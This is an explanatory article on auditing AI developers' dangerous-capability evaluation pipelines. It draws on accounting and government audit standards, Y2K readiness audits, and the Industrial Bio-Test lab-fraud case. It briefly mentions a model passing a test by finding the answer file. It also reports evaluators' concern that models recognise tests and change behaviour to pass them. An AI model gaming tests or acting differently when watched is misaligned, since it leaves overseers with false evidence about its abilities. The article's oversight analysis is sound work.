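# Auditing the internal evaluation and logging pipelines of AI developers

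## What auditors examine before an outcome can be seen

Companies that build the most capable AI models test those models themselves, measuring, for example, how much a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They keep records of the tests and base their decisions to train a model further or release it partly on that evidence. An auditor checks whether the tests, records and decisions work as they should. The auditor may repeat some tests as a check, but this is a different job from retesting the model.

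Outsiders cannot do this work from published reports. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and usually doesn't let a reader judge whether the results hold in other settings or whether the developer softened or withheld bad ones. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* likewise found that system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

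An auditor often cannot judge a safety system by whether it prevents harm, because serious harm is rare and because the developer must decide on a release before the release can hurt anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with poor safeguards has a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident in any year, and a developer with good safeguards has a 0.2 per cent chance. The first has a 98 per cent chance of getting through a year without incident and the second a 99.8 per cent chance, so one quiet year barely helps to tell them apart. Over ten years the chances are about 82 per cent and 98 per cent, so even a quiet decade is weak evidence, and by then both developers would have replaced their models and safeguards many times.

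Testing failures are also hard to notice. When a test misses a dangerous ability, the developer gets a reassuring result, so nobody has a reason to look again.

When auditors can't yet see an outcome, they examine the controls, which are the rules, checks and devices meant to prevent or catch errors. Similarly, a fire inspector can conclude that a hotel's sprinklers would fail without waiting for a fire. She reads the plans, checks that the pipes hold water and looks at the maintenance log.

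### Design, implementation and operation

An auditor first considers a control's design, which means asking whether the control would achieve its purpose if everyone followed it. This test comes from *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing the controls behind a listed company's accounts. For example, a developer might require every test of a dangerous capability to leave a transcript, the stored record of what the model did. A rule that saves transcripts only from completed runs has a design fault if a crashed run could also reveal something about the capability. Lacking a necessary control altogether is also a design fault.

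A control is implemented if it exists outside the policy document. Graduate School USA's *Government Standards for Auditing Internal Controls*, a guide to the federal rules, lists implementation alongside design and operating effectiveness as things auditors evaluate in computer systems. For the transcript rule, an auditor would look in the test software for the code that writes the file and check that it is switched on.

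To assess operation, auditors examine how a control performed across repeated runs over weeks or months. The PCAOB has them check that the control works as designed and that the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. A safety reviewer who carefully reads and signs every release form but lacks the authority to stop a release would fail that test.

The PCAOB ranks ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily give. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. For the transcript rule, the weakest evidence would be the head of testing's assurance that the system saves everything. An auditor learns more by watching an engineer start a run, and more still by looking for the files from past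 runs. She gets the strongest evidence by starting a run herself, stopping it halfway, and checking whether a transcript was saved.

A control can pass without working every time. The PCAOB accepts that controls cannot give absolute protection, and it leaves the auditor to judge what a given lapse means. It also notes that it generally takes less evidence to show that a control is ineffective than to show that it is effective. Three lost transcripts with a common cause may be enough to show that a control is ineffective, while finding three intact ones is very little evidence that it works.

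### Performance audits and their evidence

This kind of check is a form of performance auditing, which examines whether a programme or organisation works as it should, measured against stated criteria. The main American rules are in *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book and published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. The 2024 revision applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. The rules were developed for auditing public money, but auditors of other entities may also choose to follow them.

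In GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, the part of the Yellow Book that classifies audits (GAGAS stands for generally accepted government auditing standards), a performance audit provides "objective analysis, findings, and conclusions". These should help managers and overseers to improve a programme, reduce its costs, decide on corrections and answer to the public. GAO groups the possible objectives under four heads, which can overlap in one audit:

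- Effectiveness and results: does the programme achieve its goals, and at what cost?
- Internal control: do the organisation's own procedures give reasonable assurance that its operations work and its reports are reliable?
- Compliance: does the organisation obey the laws, contracts and other requirements that bind it?
- Prospective analysis: what can an auditor conclude about information that rests on assumptions about future events, and about what the organisation might do in response?

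Prospective analysis deserves more attention than its place at the end of the list suggests. According to GAO, it includes examining the assumptions behind management's own forecasts. A developer that releases a model because it failed a set of hacking tests is forecasting that a model which fails these tests will not help real attackers much. Without making a rival forecast, an auditor can examine what support the developer has for this assumption, whether anyone tried to refute it, and what the company plans to do if it proves wrong.

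Performance audits also suit this subject because they do not require a prior statement from management for the auditor to check. According to the planning rules in GAO's *Requirements*, the auditor measures the subject matter herself and reports on it. She can therefore find that a developer's records are incomplete even if the developer never claimed to keep complete records.

GAO's *Requirements* calls for evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. It is appropriate when it is relevant, valid and reliable, and GAO adds that a large volume of evidence cannot make up for the lack of any of these. Ten thousand transcripts from an earlier version of a model may be irrelevant to the version on sale. Scores from a test that the model passed by finding the answer file would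 be invalid, because they do not represent the ability the test is supposed to measure. Scores would be unreliable if the same transcripts earned different marks on different days and nobody could explain why.

Nearly everything an auditor of an AI developer sees comes from the developer. GAO's guidance calls for caution with such material. It generally ranks what auditors observe or compute themselves above what they learn indirectly, original documents above copies, and information from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party above information from the management under audit. It also gives more weight to interviews in which people can speak freely. When auditors rely on information from officials, they must find out what those officials did to ensure it was reliable. When auditors extract computer data themselves, they must still consider whether the data are complete and accurate.

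### The four parts of a finding

A finding in a performance audit can have four elements: criteria, condition, cause, and effect or potential effect. In an invented example, an AI developer's written policy requires a transcript for every dangerous-capability run. The developer did 1,200 such runs on one model between March and May. An auditor picks 60 at random and finds 6 have no transcript.

The criteria describe what should happen, and here they come from the developer's policy. GAO accepts an organisation's own policies as criteria, along with laws, technical standards, expert opinion and the practice of comparable organisations. But suitable criteria must be relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, and must not lead the auditor to omit significant information. The last condition matters when the audited organisation wrote the criteria. If the policy had covered only "completed"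 runs, the audit might have left out the six gaps.

The condition, meaning what the auditor found, is that 6 of 60 sampled runs (10 per cent) lack a transcript. The rate among all 1,200 runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 20 per cent.

The cause explains the gap between the two. Suppose all six runs hit their time limit, and the software writes the transcript only when a run ends normally. The engineers followed the procedure and the procedure was wrong, so this is a fault of design. If staff had turned off recording to save storage space, it would be a fault of operation, and the remedy would be supervision rather than new code. GAO suggests that auditors assess whether the evidence makes a convincing case for the stated cause. Here the auditor can check the 54 runs that have transcripts. The explanation is well supported if none of them hit the time limit, and wrong if twenty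 did.

The effect is what happened, or could happen, as a result of the problem. Suppose the developer counted 12 successes in the 60 runs, a rate of 20 per cent, and treated the six unrecorded runs as failures. If all six actually succeeded, the rate was 18 in 60, or 30 per cent. Suppose also that the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 25 per cent or above. If the sample is typical, the missing records could have hidden a result that should have changed the decision, and no one can now find out whether they did. GAO's standards allow an auditor to report this potential effect as grounds for corrective action.

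If the auditor's task is only to establish the current state of the records, GAO treats a well-documented condition as enough, without the other three parts.

### Material weakness

In the invented example, no harm followed, and the reported 20 per cent may be correct. Auditors of company accounts have an established way to deal with such cases. They call the most serious kind of control failure a material weakness. CFGI's *CFO's Guide to Significant Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses* reproduces PCAOB's definition of this as a deficiency, or several together, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is an error in the published accounts. Broadly, it is material if it is large enough to matter to people who rely on those accounts.

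PCAOB states that a company's controls can have a material weakness even when its accounts contain no material misstatement. It bases the severity of a deficiency on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, not on whether one has occurred. The auditor can judge severity without putting a percentage on the likelihood. Small deficiencies that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness, and a single material weakness prevents the auditor from concluding that the company's controls are effective.

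The idea applies fairly well to model testing, with a wrong test result in place of the misstatement. The error is material if it could change a decision about training or release. The lost transcripts therefore look serious, because the possible error runs from 20 to 30 per cent, and the developer's threshold falls within that range. The developer might answer that another control makes up for the gap. The PCAOB allows this if the compensating control is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. A separate log of every command the model issued might meet that standard, since an auditor could rebuild the six runs from it, but a monthly chart of average success rates would not.

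The comparison with financial audits is weaker on criteria. The PCAOB expects the auditor and management to judge controls over accounts by the same recognised framework, but AI evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports include. An auditor of a developer may therefore have to argue from scratch how large an error in a test result must be to matter, and the developer may disagree. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free to set their own metrics and criteria, partly so that they do more than confirm the approach the company selected.

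### How much assurance, and for what time

Two auditors can look at the same records and offer very different levels of assurance. GAO distinguishes these levels most clearly for attestation engagements, in which an auditor judges a subject, or another party's statement about it, against criteria. In an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion with reasonable assurance, the same level as in an audit of accounts. In a review, she does less work and gives limited assurance, reporting only whether she found anything that needs material correction. In a narrower service, called agreed-upon procedures, she carries out specified checks and reports the results without an opinion or conclusion.

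After an examination that went well, an auditor might give the opinion that the developer kept its records as the transcript policy requires, in all material respects. After a clean review, the auditor would state that nothing had come to their attention to suggest otherwise. In a report on agreed-upon procedures, the auditor might say that they looked for 60 transcripts and found 54. The same auditor could issue all three reports, and a hurried reader could take any of them to mean that the records are in order. Under GAO's rules, review-level work does not include reporting on internal control, so a review is a poor tool for finding out whether a developer's controls work. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI developers, meant to show how much an auditor had to rely on the company's word.

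Assurance also depends on what the auditor could see. If a company restricts the scope of an audit of its financial controls, the PCAOB requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion or to withdraw.

Auditors following PCAOB standards give their opinion on a company's controls as of one date, usually the end of its financial year, though they test the controls over a longer period to support it. If management replaces a faulty control before that date, and the new one has been running long enough to test, the auditor does not have to test the old one for that opinion. A company whose control failed throughout June can therefore receive a clean opinion as of 31 December.

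A report on an AI developer's controls as of release day would be the wrong one to rely on, because the evidence behind a release comes from the weeks or months before it. The report could describe a recording system that engineers had repaired the previous afternoon, after the important tests had run on the broken one. A report on the whole testing period avoids this problem, and GAO requires performance auditors to define the period under review as part of an audit's scope.

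A report on a past period can become outdated because the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

### The evaluation pipeline, step by step

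The PCAOB recommends a walkthrough to learn how a company produces its accounts. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and questions them at each important point. At an AI developer, the auditor would similarly follow one test run from the choice of task to the decision based on it. Arrangements differ between companies, but the process generally has these steps.

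| Step | What happens | The auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The developer writes or chooses problems that stand for a danger, such as breaking into a practice network. | Do the tasks represent the danger, and did anyone drop some after seeing results? |
| Model version | Staff select a saved copy of the model, with its safeguards on or off. | Is this the version that the decision concerns? |
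| Harness | Software around the model gives it tools, instructions and a limit on time. | Could the model show its full ability under these settings, and are the settings on record? |
| Run | The model attempts the task, often many times. | Does the list of runs include crashed and abandoned attempts? |
| Scorer | A program, another model or a person decides whether the attempt succeeded. | Would a careful person who read the whole attempt agree? |
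| Transcript store | The system saves what the model did, sometimes with its written reasoning. | Is each record complete, original and safe from later changes? |
| Analysis | Staff exclude faulty runs and combine the rest into a figure. | What rule governed the exclusions, and does a fresh calculation give the same figure? |
| Report | The developer writes up the results for its managers and, often more briefly, for the public. | Does every figure lead back to actual runs, and did the unfavourable results stay in? |
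| Decision | Managers continue training, add safeguards, postpone the release or approve it. | Did they have the results in time, and did they follow the company's own policy? |

An auditor can trace a published figure back through this chain to its runs to check whether they support it. The auditor can also trace runs forward to the report to find any that were dropped along the way, which tracing backward would miss.

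Even tracing forward from runs to transcripts requires a full list of runs. In the invented example, the auditor drew her 60 runs from a list of 1,200. If the developer had compiled that list from the transcript store, every run on it would have had a transcript, and the policy would have seemed to work perfectly. She needs a list from another source, such as the records of the computing cluster that executed the runs.

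An auditor can recalculate a success rate in minutes and rescore saved transcripts at modest expense. Repeating the runs is more expensive and gives a looser check, because a model can act differently each time it attempts the same task. A second set of runs should produce a similar success rate, and the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a difference to accept.

Errors early in the evaluation pipeline are the hardest to detect from the final results. For example, a harness with too short a time limit makes a capable model look weak. The scorer correctly marks the attempts as failures, the transcripts are stored in full, and the arithmetic is right, but managers still get a wrong answer about what the model can do. Inspecting the records therefore cannot replace asking about the tasks and settings.

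Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and further testing before a developer decides on a release. The auditor has to establish which round of testing produced the figures in the final report and whether the model changed afterwards.

Even if every step of the pipeline is sound, the results may not predict what the model will do in use. Alex Mallen, of the research group Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results show much beyond the settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. An audit of the pipeline can establish with some confidence that a developer measured what it claims to have measured. The evidence is thinner for prospective analysis of how the model will behave in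 use, so an auditor's conclusions there should be more modest.

### GAO's accountability framework for AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies the agency's audit methods to AI. It lists 31 practices in governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions to ask and procedures to follow for each. Auditors should check that an organisation has set clear goals and responsibilities for its AI system, knows where its data came from and how reliable they are, and watches for changes in the system's behaviour once it is in use.

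The part on performance is the most relevant to the evaluation pipeline. GAO wants organisations to define metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible" and to document their test plans well enough for auditors to reproduce the results. It tells auditors to collect the test documents, interview the developers, identify who is responsible for testing, and ask whether anyone has deliberately tried to make the system fail. When auditors assess a system's separate components, GAO also has them run test cases through the models, which is the strongest kind of evidence on PCAOB's scale. Participants in GAO's expert forum for the project went further and said that outside assessors should receive test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code.

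GAO wrote the framework mainly for government bodies that use AI, although its full title also mentions "other entities". *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (Mayo, 2021), a message from a GAO official to the federal standards institute, describes the intended readers as federal programme managers who oversee AI systems and third-party auditors who assess them. The examples suit those readers: police use of facial recognition, software that supports doctors' decisions, and a system's uneven accuracy across groups of people. An auditor at a company that builds frontier models could use the questions about test documents and reproducible results almost unchanged. To judge a decision to release a model with dangerous abilities, she would also need criteria for that decision, from the developer's policy or from the law.

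## How United States auditors checked readiness for the year 2000

In the late 1990s, auditors in the United States had to judge the government's preparations for a computer failure that had not yet happened. Many government systems stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 might subtract 60 from 00, get minus 60, and stop or refuse that person a benefit.

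The audit agency GAO warned in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), its guide to assessing agencies' preparations, that tax returns, veterans' payments and disability benefits could go wrong on January 1, 2000. In testimony with the same main title, Willemssen (1998), a GAO director, told Congress that GAO had issued more than 50 reports and statements on the problem. Nearly all of this work concerned whether agencies were doing what was needed and whether their progress reports were true.

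### What an agency had to show

GAO called a system compliant if it processed dates correctly from, into and between the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, including leap years. GAO divided the work of making systems compliant into five phases.

| Phase | The agency's task | What it had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Explain the problem to senior managers and put someone in charge. | A written strategy, formal backing from executives, and a programme manager with an office and staff |
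| Assessment | Find every system and decide which ones mattered most. | An inventory of systems and the links between them, a ranking by importance and expected failure date, and plans for testing |
| Renovation | Convert, replace or retire the systems. | A record of every change, progress against budget and schedule, and notice to everyone who exchanged data with the system |
| Validation | Test the converted and replaced systems. | Test plans, a separate test facility, and tests of each component alone and in combination |
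| Implementation | Put the systems into service. | Finished acceptance tests, working data exchanges, and plans for failure and recovery |

The later phases all depended on the inventory. If an agency left a system off the list, nobody would repair or test it, and the omission would not lower the agency's percentage of compliant systems. GAO therefore wanted agencies to include systems outside their computer departments, such as telephone switches and the equipment that ran their buildings.

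Because the date was fixed, auditors could report a problem long before anything broke. GAO worked back from it and estimated that agencies should finish renovation by mid-1998 and acceptance testing by autumn 1999. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest departments and agencies said they had completed even the assessment phase, and the other 12 accounted for about 70 per cent of the expected cost. GAO also expected testing to take more than a year and possibly over half of each programme's resources, so an agency that was late with repairs would probably have to shorten its testing.

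The guide ends with a checklist. Its validation section has a box for an agency to tick after performing each kind of test, but has no box for recording whether the systems passed.

### The evidence from tests

GAO's companion guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), covers testing at more length. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary, an agency first sets up an organisation for testing, then designs, runs and reports on tests at four levels. Programmers test a single piece of software, then related pieces together, then the whole system. The fourth level is an end-to-end test, which checks that several systems can do a shared job together. In Willemssen's example, an electronic Medicare payment might pass through computers at the health department, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. The payment could fail even if each system passed its own tests, for instance because one sent a four-digit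 year to another that expected two digits.

When GAO reviewed end-to-end tests at the Defense Department, it looked for defined boundaries, commitments from the organisations that exchanged data, prepared procedures and test data, exit criteria, and documented results. Exit criteria are the conditions a test must meet before it can be considered finished, and they supply much of what the 1997 checklist lacked. GAO's auditors read about and attended tests in four areas of the department's work, and judged that each one generally followed these steps.

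The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1999) picked systems that bureaus had already reported as compliant and that seemed most critical to their missions, then read the test plans, test cases and results. Choosing from systems reported as compliant makes sense when auditors are worried about overstatement, because false claims of readiness can only be found among those systems.

A well-documented test could also provide no additional assurance. Department of Defense auditors reviewing personnel systems found this with an end-to-end test that reused data from earlier certification. They recommended that the Navy re-examine the connections between its mission-critical personnel systems and scan all their software. Auditors also had no settled standard for how much testing was enough. GAO knew of no generally accepted standards for the measures of test coverage, readiness, schedule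 and defects covered in its June 1998 letter, *Year 2000 Testing Metrics*.

### What agencies reported and what auditors found

In November 1997 the Defense Department counted 430 of its mission-critical systems as compliant. The department's Inspector General, its internal auditor, checked how managers had certified a sample of them. According to Willemssen, the Inspector General estimated that almost three quarters of the 430 systems (roughly 300) had never been certified as compliant by the responsible parts of the department.

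Press accounts of the same audit differ on what the remaining quarter was. Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998) describes it as the share of systems that were compliant, while Route Fifty's *IG* (1999) describes it as the share that staff had tested before certifying them. Willemssen's version is the narrowest, and probably the safest because he cites the Inspector General's report directly. A system without a certificate might have worked correctly in 2000, but the department had no good basis for saying that it would.

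The department's rules were part of the problem. Ullrich, an official at a Defense weapons agency whose readiness report the Inspector General had also criticised, replied that the first version of the department's year-2000 plan did not require testing. Managers could certify their own systems with a checklist, Route Fifty reported. Some units certified systems on the word of other organisations without checking it, according to Nextgov. The checklist rule was a fault in the design of the control, since a manager could follow it exactly and certify a system that nobody had tested. Counting uncertified systems as compliant was a fault in how the control was operated, because staff had skipped even the checklist.

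In May 1998 the Agriculture Department wrongly reported 15 systems as compliant. They were replacements that were still in development or only planned. Willemssen said the department intended to take them off the list.

These reports went into the government's overall compliance figure. In May 1998 the major departments and agencies said that 2,914 of their 7,336 mission-critical systems, about 40 per cent, were compliant, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. The Office of Management and Budget, which tracked progress for the White House, relied mainly on agency reports that nobody had consistently verified. The Defense Department had 2,965 mission-critical systems that August, equal to about two fifths of the government's May total, so bad reporting there could distort the overall figure.

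The health department and federal auditors disagreed about which systems could be called compliant in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare expected to process over a billion claims a year, many of them through systems run by outside contractors. By early 1999 the department reported that all 25 internal mission-critical systems and 54 of the 78 external ones were compliant. In GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999), auditors called the external figure "considerably overstated". All 54 systems had qualifications, meaning listed exceptions to the claim of compliance, and some were very significant.

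The agency that ran Medicare disagreed. *Will HCFA be able to pay up on Jan. 1, 2000?*, a news article from the time, reports that the agency's head, Nancy-Ann DeParle, told Congress that the qualifications were minor, that GAO was overstating the risks, and that the contractor hired to independently verify the work shared her view. GAO cited the same contractor for nearly the opposite conclusion, that the systems had made progress but still needed some repair and a significant amount of retesting before they could be considered compliant. The number of repaired systems was 54 of 78 if those with open exceptions counted, and none if they did not. GAO's position seems stronger, since a system that needs more repair is hard to call repaired, but DeParle could fairly say that "none" hid real progress. The agency could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing the exceptions next to the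 total.

### Independent checks and plans for failure

GAO's advice on independent verification became firmer as cases like these came in. In its 1997 guide, GAO said only that agencies "may consider" it, and that their own quality staff and internal auditors could do the work. By April 1998, GAO was recommending that the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion require every agency to have a strategy for independent verification, involving inspectors general or other independent organisations. In *Defense Computers*, a review of how the Defense Department managed its tests, GAO also asked for independent quality assurance of the results.

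There is some evidence that independent checks were worthwhile. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* records that they had in some cases found serious problems in systems that their owners had already reported as compliant. This finding is more useful than another count of missing forms because it concerns faults in the systems themselves.

Verification could not remove all the risk. GAO estimated in its 1997 guide that formal testing generally uncovers 80 to 90 per cent of software errors, and that the rest come to light in use. Agencies therefore needed contingency plans for how they would keep working if a system failed, for example by having clerks process payments by hand. Such plans also help when reporting is unreliable, because they can work even if managers are wrong about which systems are ready. GAO's guidance on contingency planning had agencies analyse which failures would hurt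 them most and, in the final phase, test the plan itself.

Agencies were slow to draft contingency plans. Willemssen told Congress that only four had reported doing so for their core work by May 1998. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1998) lists a lack of workable contingency plans among the problems found by over 100 audits and inspections. When the department's auditors sorted the reports issued between October 1998 and February 1999 by type of problem, contingency planning came first with 23 reports, ahead of testing with 15 and progress reporting with 10. Testing and contingency planning could also partly substitute for each other. After the department left its main civilian personnel system out of an end-to-end test, its auditors wrote that the system's contingency plan had become more important.

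### What the quiet New Year showed

According to GAO, by March 1999 agencies were reporting 92 per cent of the government's mission-critical systems as compliant, although 11 agencies had missed the official deadline. The date change caused little disruption, and GAO concluded in a later report on lessons learned that the government had met the challenge. GAO knew the programme well, but it was partly judging its own advice, because it had written the guides and pressed agencies to follow them.

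The argument that repair prevented failures is that the code did contain two-digit years, and their effects on a program could be predicted. Agencies found and changed the affected programs, which then kept working. On this account, auditors helped by finding, while there was still time to act, the agencies that had fallen behind or overstated their readiness.

Sceptics reply that some countries spent little on preparation and also saw few failures. If the fault had been as dangerous as American officials feared, those countries should have had serious disruption in January 2000. On this view, the United States spent a great deal to prevent failures that mostly would not have happened, or that staff could have fixed cheaply as they occurred.

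The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the countries differed in more than their spending. Willemssen described the United States as the world's most computer-dependent country, with close to half of all computer capacity, and many of its government systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented. A country with fewer or newer systems had less to repair, and a supplier that corrected a commercial program for American customers could send it the same version. It is also hard to establish which countries were unprepared. Willemssen cited an informal World Bank survey from June 1998 in which only 18 of 127 countries had a national programme, but 65 gave no conclusive information. All of them also had another eighteen months to act.

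Still, the sceptics have a point about cost, because if similar systems elsewhere went unrepaired without serious harm, some of the American work was probably unnecessary. To find out how much, one would have to compare repaired and unrepaired systems of the same kind and age, and count small errors as well as stoppages.

Engineers could test a single system much better, and without waiting for the new year, by setting the clock on a test copy forward to January 2000 and running the program before and after the repair. If the old version failed and the new one worked, the repair had removed a real fault. This would not show that the auditors deserved credit, because the agency might have found the fault without them. The strongest evidence for crediting them would be a case where the owner had declared a system ready and an outside checker then found a fault that would have stopped it.

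An absence of failures does not by itself show that controls worked. Nor does it show that they were unnecessary.

The year 2000 auditors had an easier job than most people who audit preparations for a rare harm. They knew exactly what the fault was and what a correct result looked like. Every repair had to be finished by a date that no agency could move. They could also count the systems, though not perfectly. Willemssen reported in August 1998 that the Navy still lacked complete and reliable information on its systems. By contrast, an auditor who asks whether an AI developer's tests would catch a dangerous ability has no agreed list of the forms that ability could take, and no date after which the question is settled.

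## How regulators inspect the records of laboratory safety tests

When a company has a new drug or pesticide tested on animals, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, and the company paying for the test hopes for a particular one. Auditing such tests is therefore more like auditing an AI developer than year 2000 auditing was. In the 1970s, American regulators discovered that they had approved products based on unreliable test reports. They responded with rules on how laboratories must run and record safety tests, so that an inspector can check a test after it has ended.

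### The Industrial Bio-Test case

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), based near Chicago, tested products for other companies. The Special October 1980 Grand Jury, which indicted four men who had worked there, described its work as animal studies to determine whether drugs, pesticides and other chemicals were safe and effective. IBT's clients, known as sponsors, used its reports to seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or, for pesticides, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) puts IBT's output at about 22,000 studies, between 35 and 40 per cent of all tests in the country's private laboratories.

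FDA officials inspected IBT in the last week of June 1976 and described their findings at a Senate hearing (U.S. Senate, *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977*, 1977). They examined a 22-month rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug that the FDA had approved that March. Original records were missing, the identity of animals was in question, and staff had departed from the study's written protocol. IBT had also not told the sponsor, Syntex, about some of the tumours its staff observed, so the FDA had not heard about them either.

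The FDA concluded that it could not rely on the study, which appeared to be the only long-term test of whether naproxen caused cancer. This did not mean that naproxen was carcinogenic, and the drug is still widely used. Removing an approved drug from sale was slow. Syntex distributed about 140,000 bottles of 100 tablets for sale between December 1976 and February 1977, after the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval of the drug.

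The criminal case centred on a study of TCC, an antibacterial ingredient in deodorant soap. The grand jury charged that the report described a 24-month study, although many of the animals had been in it for much less time, and that the report understated how many had died.

Testimony quoted by Rosner and Markowitz helps explain how IBT's reports could look complete. Philip Smith, a laboratory assistant, said he plotted all the body weights he could find for a study of PCBs, industrial chemicals made by Monsanto. He said his superior, Paul Wright, made up numbers "out of his head" for the periods without records. Animal caretakers reported that staff replaced dead rats with live ones without acknowledging it. In 1983 a court convicted Wright and two colleagues.

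Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, had some influence over the content of IBT's reports. When a draft report described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked IBT to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT's president agreed. Rosner and Markowitz have served as expert witnesses against Monsanto, but they base this account on the company's own documents.

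It is hard to say how many IBT studies were invalid. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) reports that the EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests, and that the affair called 15 per cent of approved pesticides into question. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017) cites the transcript of an EPA meeting as evidence that over 80 per cent of results were invalid, but it is an advocacy article and weak support for an exact share.

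The number of invalid studies does not show how many were fraudulent, because the EPA did not examine all of them. According to the agency's account of its review, from April 1982 it would not examine studies whose sponsors had chosen not to audit them, and presumed that these needed replacing. It also skipped any study that a company agreed to treat as invalid and replace. Both policies saved time, which the agency needed because searching for other studies to fill the gaps had been extremely slow. Companies then had to repeat the work. Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005) says that the EPA's audit found some studies of its weedkiller Roundup invalid, and that the company repeated them all.

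### The rules for running and recording a study

The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978, effective June 1979, according to the FDA's description of its inspection programme. IBT was one of several laboratories that had worried the agency. EPA (1983) issued similar standards and said it had proposed them after learning of the allegations against IBT.

The FDA's rules are Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their stated purpose in the current official text, eCFR's *§ 58.1 Scope*, is still to assure the "quality and integrity" of safety data. They apply to companies that test their own products and to contract laboratories. The details below come from the text reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance*.

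A study begins with a written protocol that sets out the objectives, methods, doses, measurements and their frequency, the records staff will keep and the proposed statistical methods. Staff may change the protocol later, but they must write down the change and the reason, and the study director must sign and date that record. A sponsor can therefore still change the study's aims or analysis to suit early results, but the change has to be documented.

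Management must name the study director before the study starts. This scientist is responsible for the whole study, including the analysis and the report, and so cannot blame a missing measurement on another department.

The laboratory must also determine and record the identity, strength and purity of each batch of the substance it tests, and for studies longer than four weeks it must keep a sample of each batch in reserve. If someone later doubts that the animals received the product now on sale, a chemist can analyse the sample.

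During the study, staff record their observations directly, promptly and in ink, with a date and a signature or initials. The rules define these original records, or raw data, as whatever someone would need to reconstruct and evaluate the report. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and sign and date the correction. The same principle applies to computer records, which must identify the person responsible for each change. This history of changes is called an audit trail. Without it, an inspector who finds a weight of 310 grams can't tell whether it replaced a weight of 210.

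A quality assurance unit, a person or group within the laboratory, inspects each study at intervals while it is under way. Its members must be entirely separate from the study's staff, though they share an employer. They tell management at once about serious problems and compare the final report with the raw data. They then sign a statement in the report that gives the dates of their inspections.

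The unit also keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory, with its sponsor, test substance, starting date and current status. Inspectors need this list because they cannot learn from one study's report about another study that nobody sent to the regulator. When one IBT study of PCBs turned out less favourably than Monsanto had hoped, the company arranged to repeat some of the work with new samples that it described as cleaned up. In a case like this, an inspector with a master schedule can see both studies and ask what happened to the first.

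At the end of the study, the study director sends the protocol, raw data, specimens and report to an archive that has a named keeper, an index and restricted access. The rules set several retention periods for this material and apply the shortest, which can be as little as two years after the FDA approves the product. The laboratory may therefore discard the material while the product is still on sale.

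If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. The applicant may still have to submit the results, even if they are unfavorable. The FDA can disqualify the whole laboratory, but only if it finds that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder measures would not be enough. The FDA may then presume that the laboratory's other studies are unacceptable unless whoever relies on a study shows that the problems did not affect it.

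Laboratories in the European Union follow similar principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 58* (2025) notes that these principles are tied to an arrangement for the mutual acceptance of data, under which regulators accept compliant studies from one another's countries. This reduces animal testing and saves money, but one unreliable laboratory can mislead several governments.

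### How an inspector audits a finished study

FDA inspectors visit laboratories regularly, and on some visits they audit individual studies in detail. When they audit a study for the EPA, they have to determine whether the final report accurately reflects the raw data, whether errors or bad practices may have made the study invalid, and whether staff followed the protocol.

The FDA instructs inspectors to accompany staff, if possible, when they fetch the records of a completed study. At the archive, inspectors can see whether the index works, whether other boxes are missing and how long the search takes, rather than seeing only the folder that staff bring back.

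Suppose a report says that 50 rats received the highest dose, that 38 were alive after two years, and that the survivors weighed 410 grams on average. The inspector finds the final weight entries for those 38 rats and recalculates the average. She checks that each entry has a date and initials, that the person named was working that day, and that someone had calibrated the scales.

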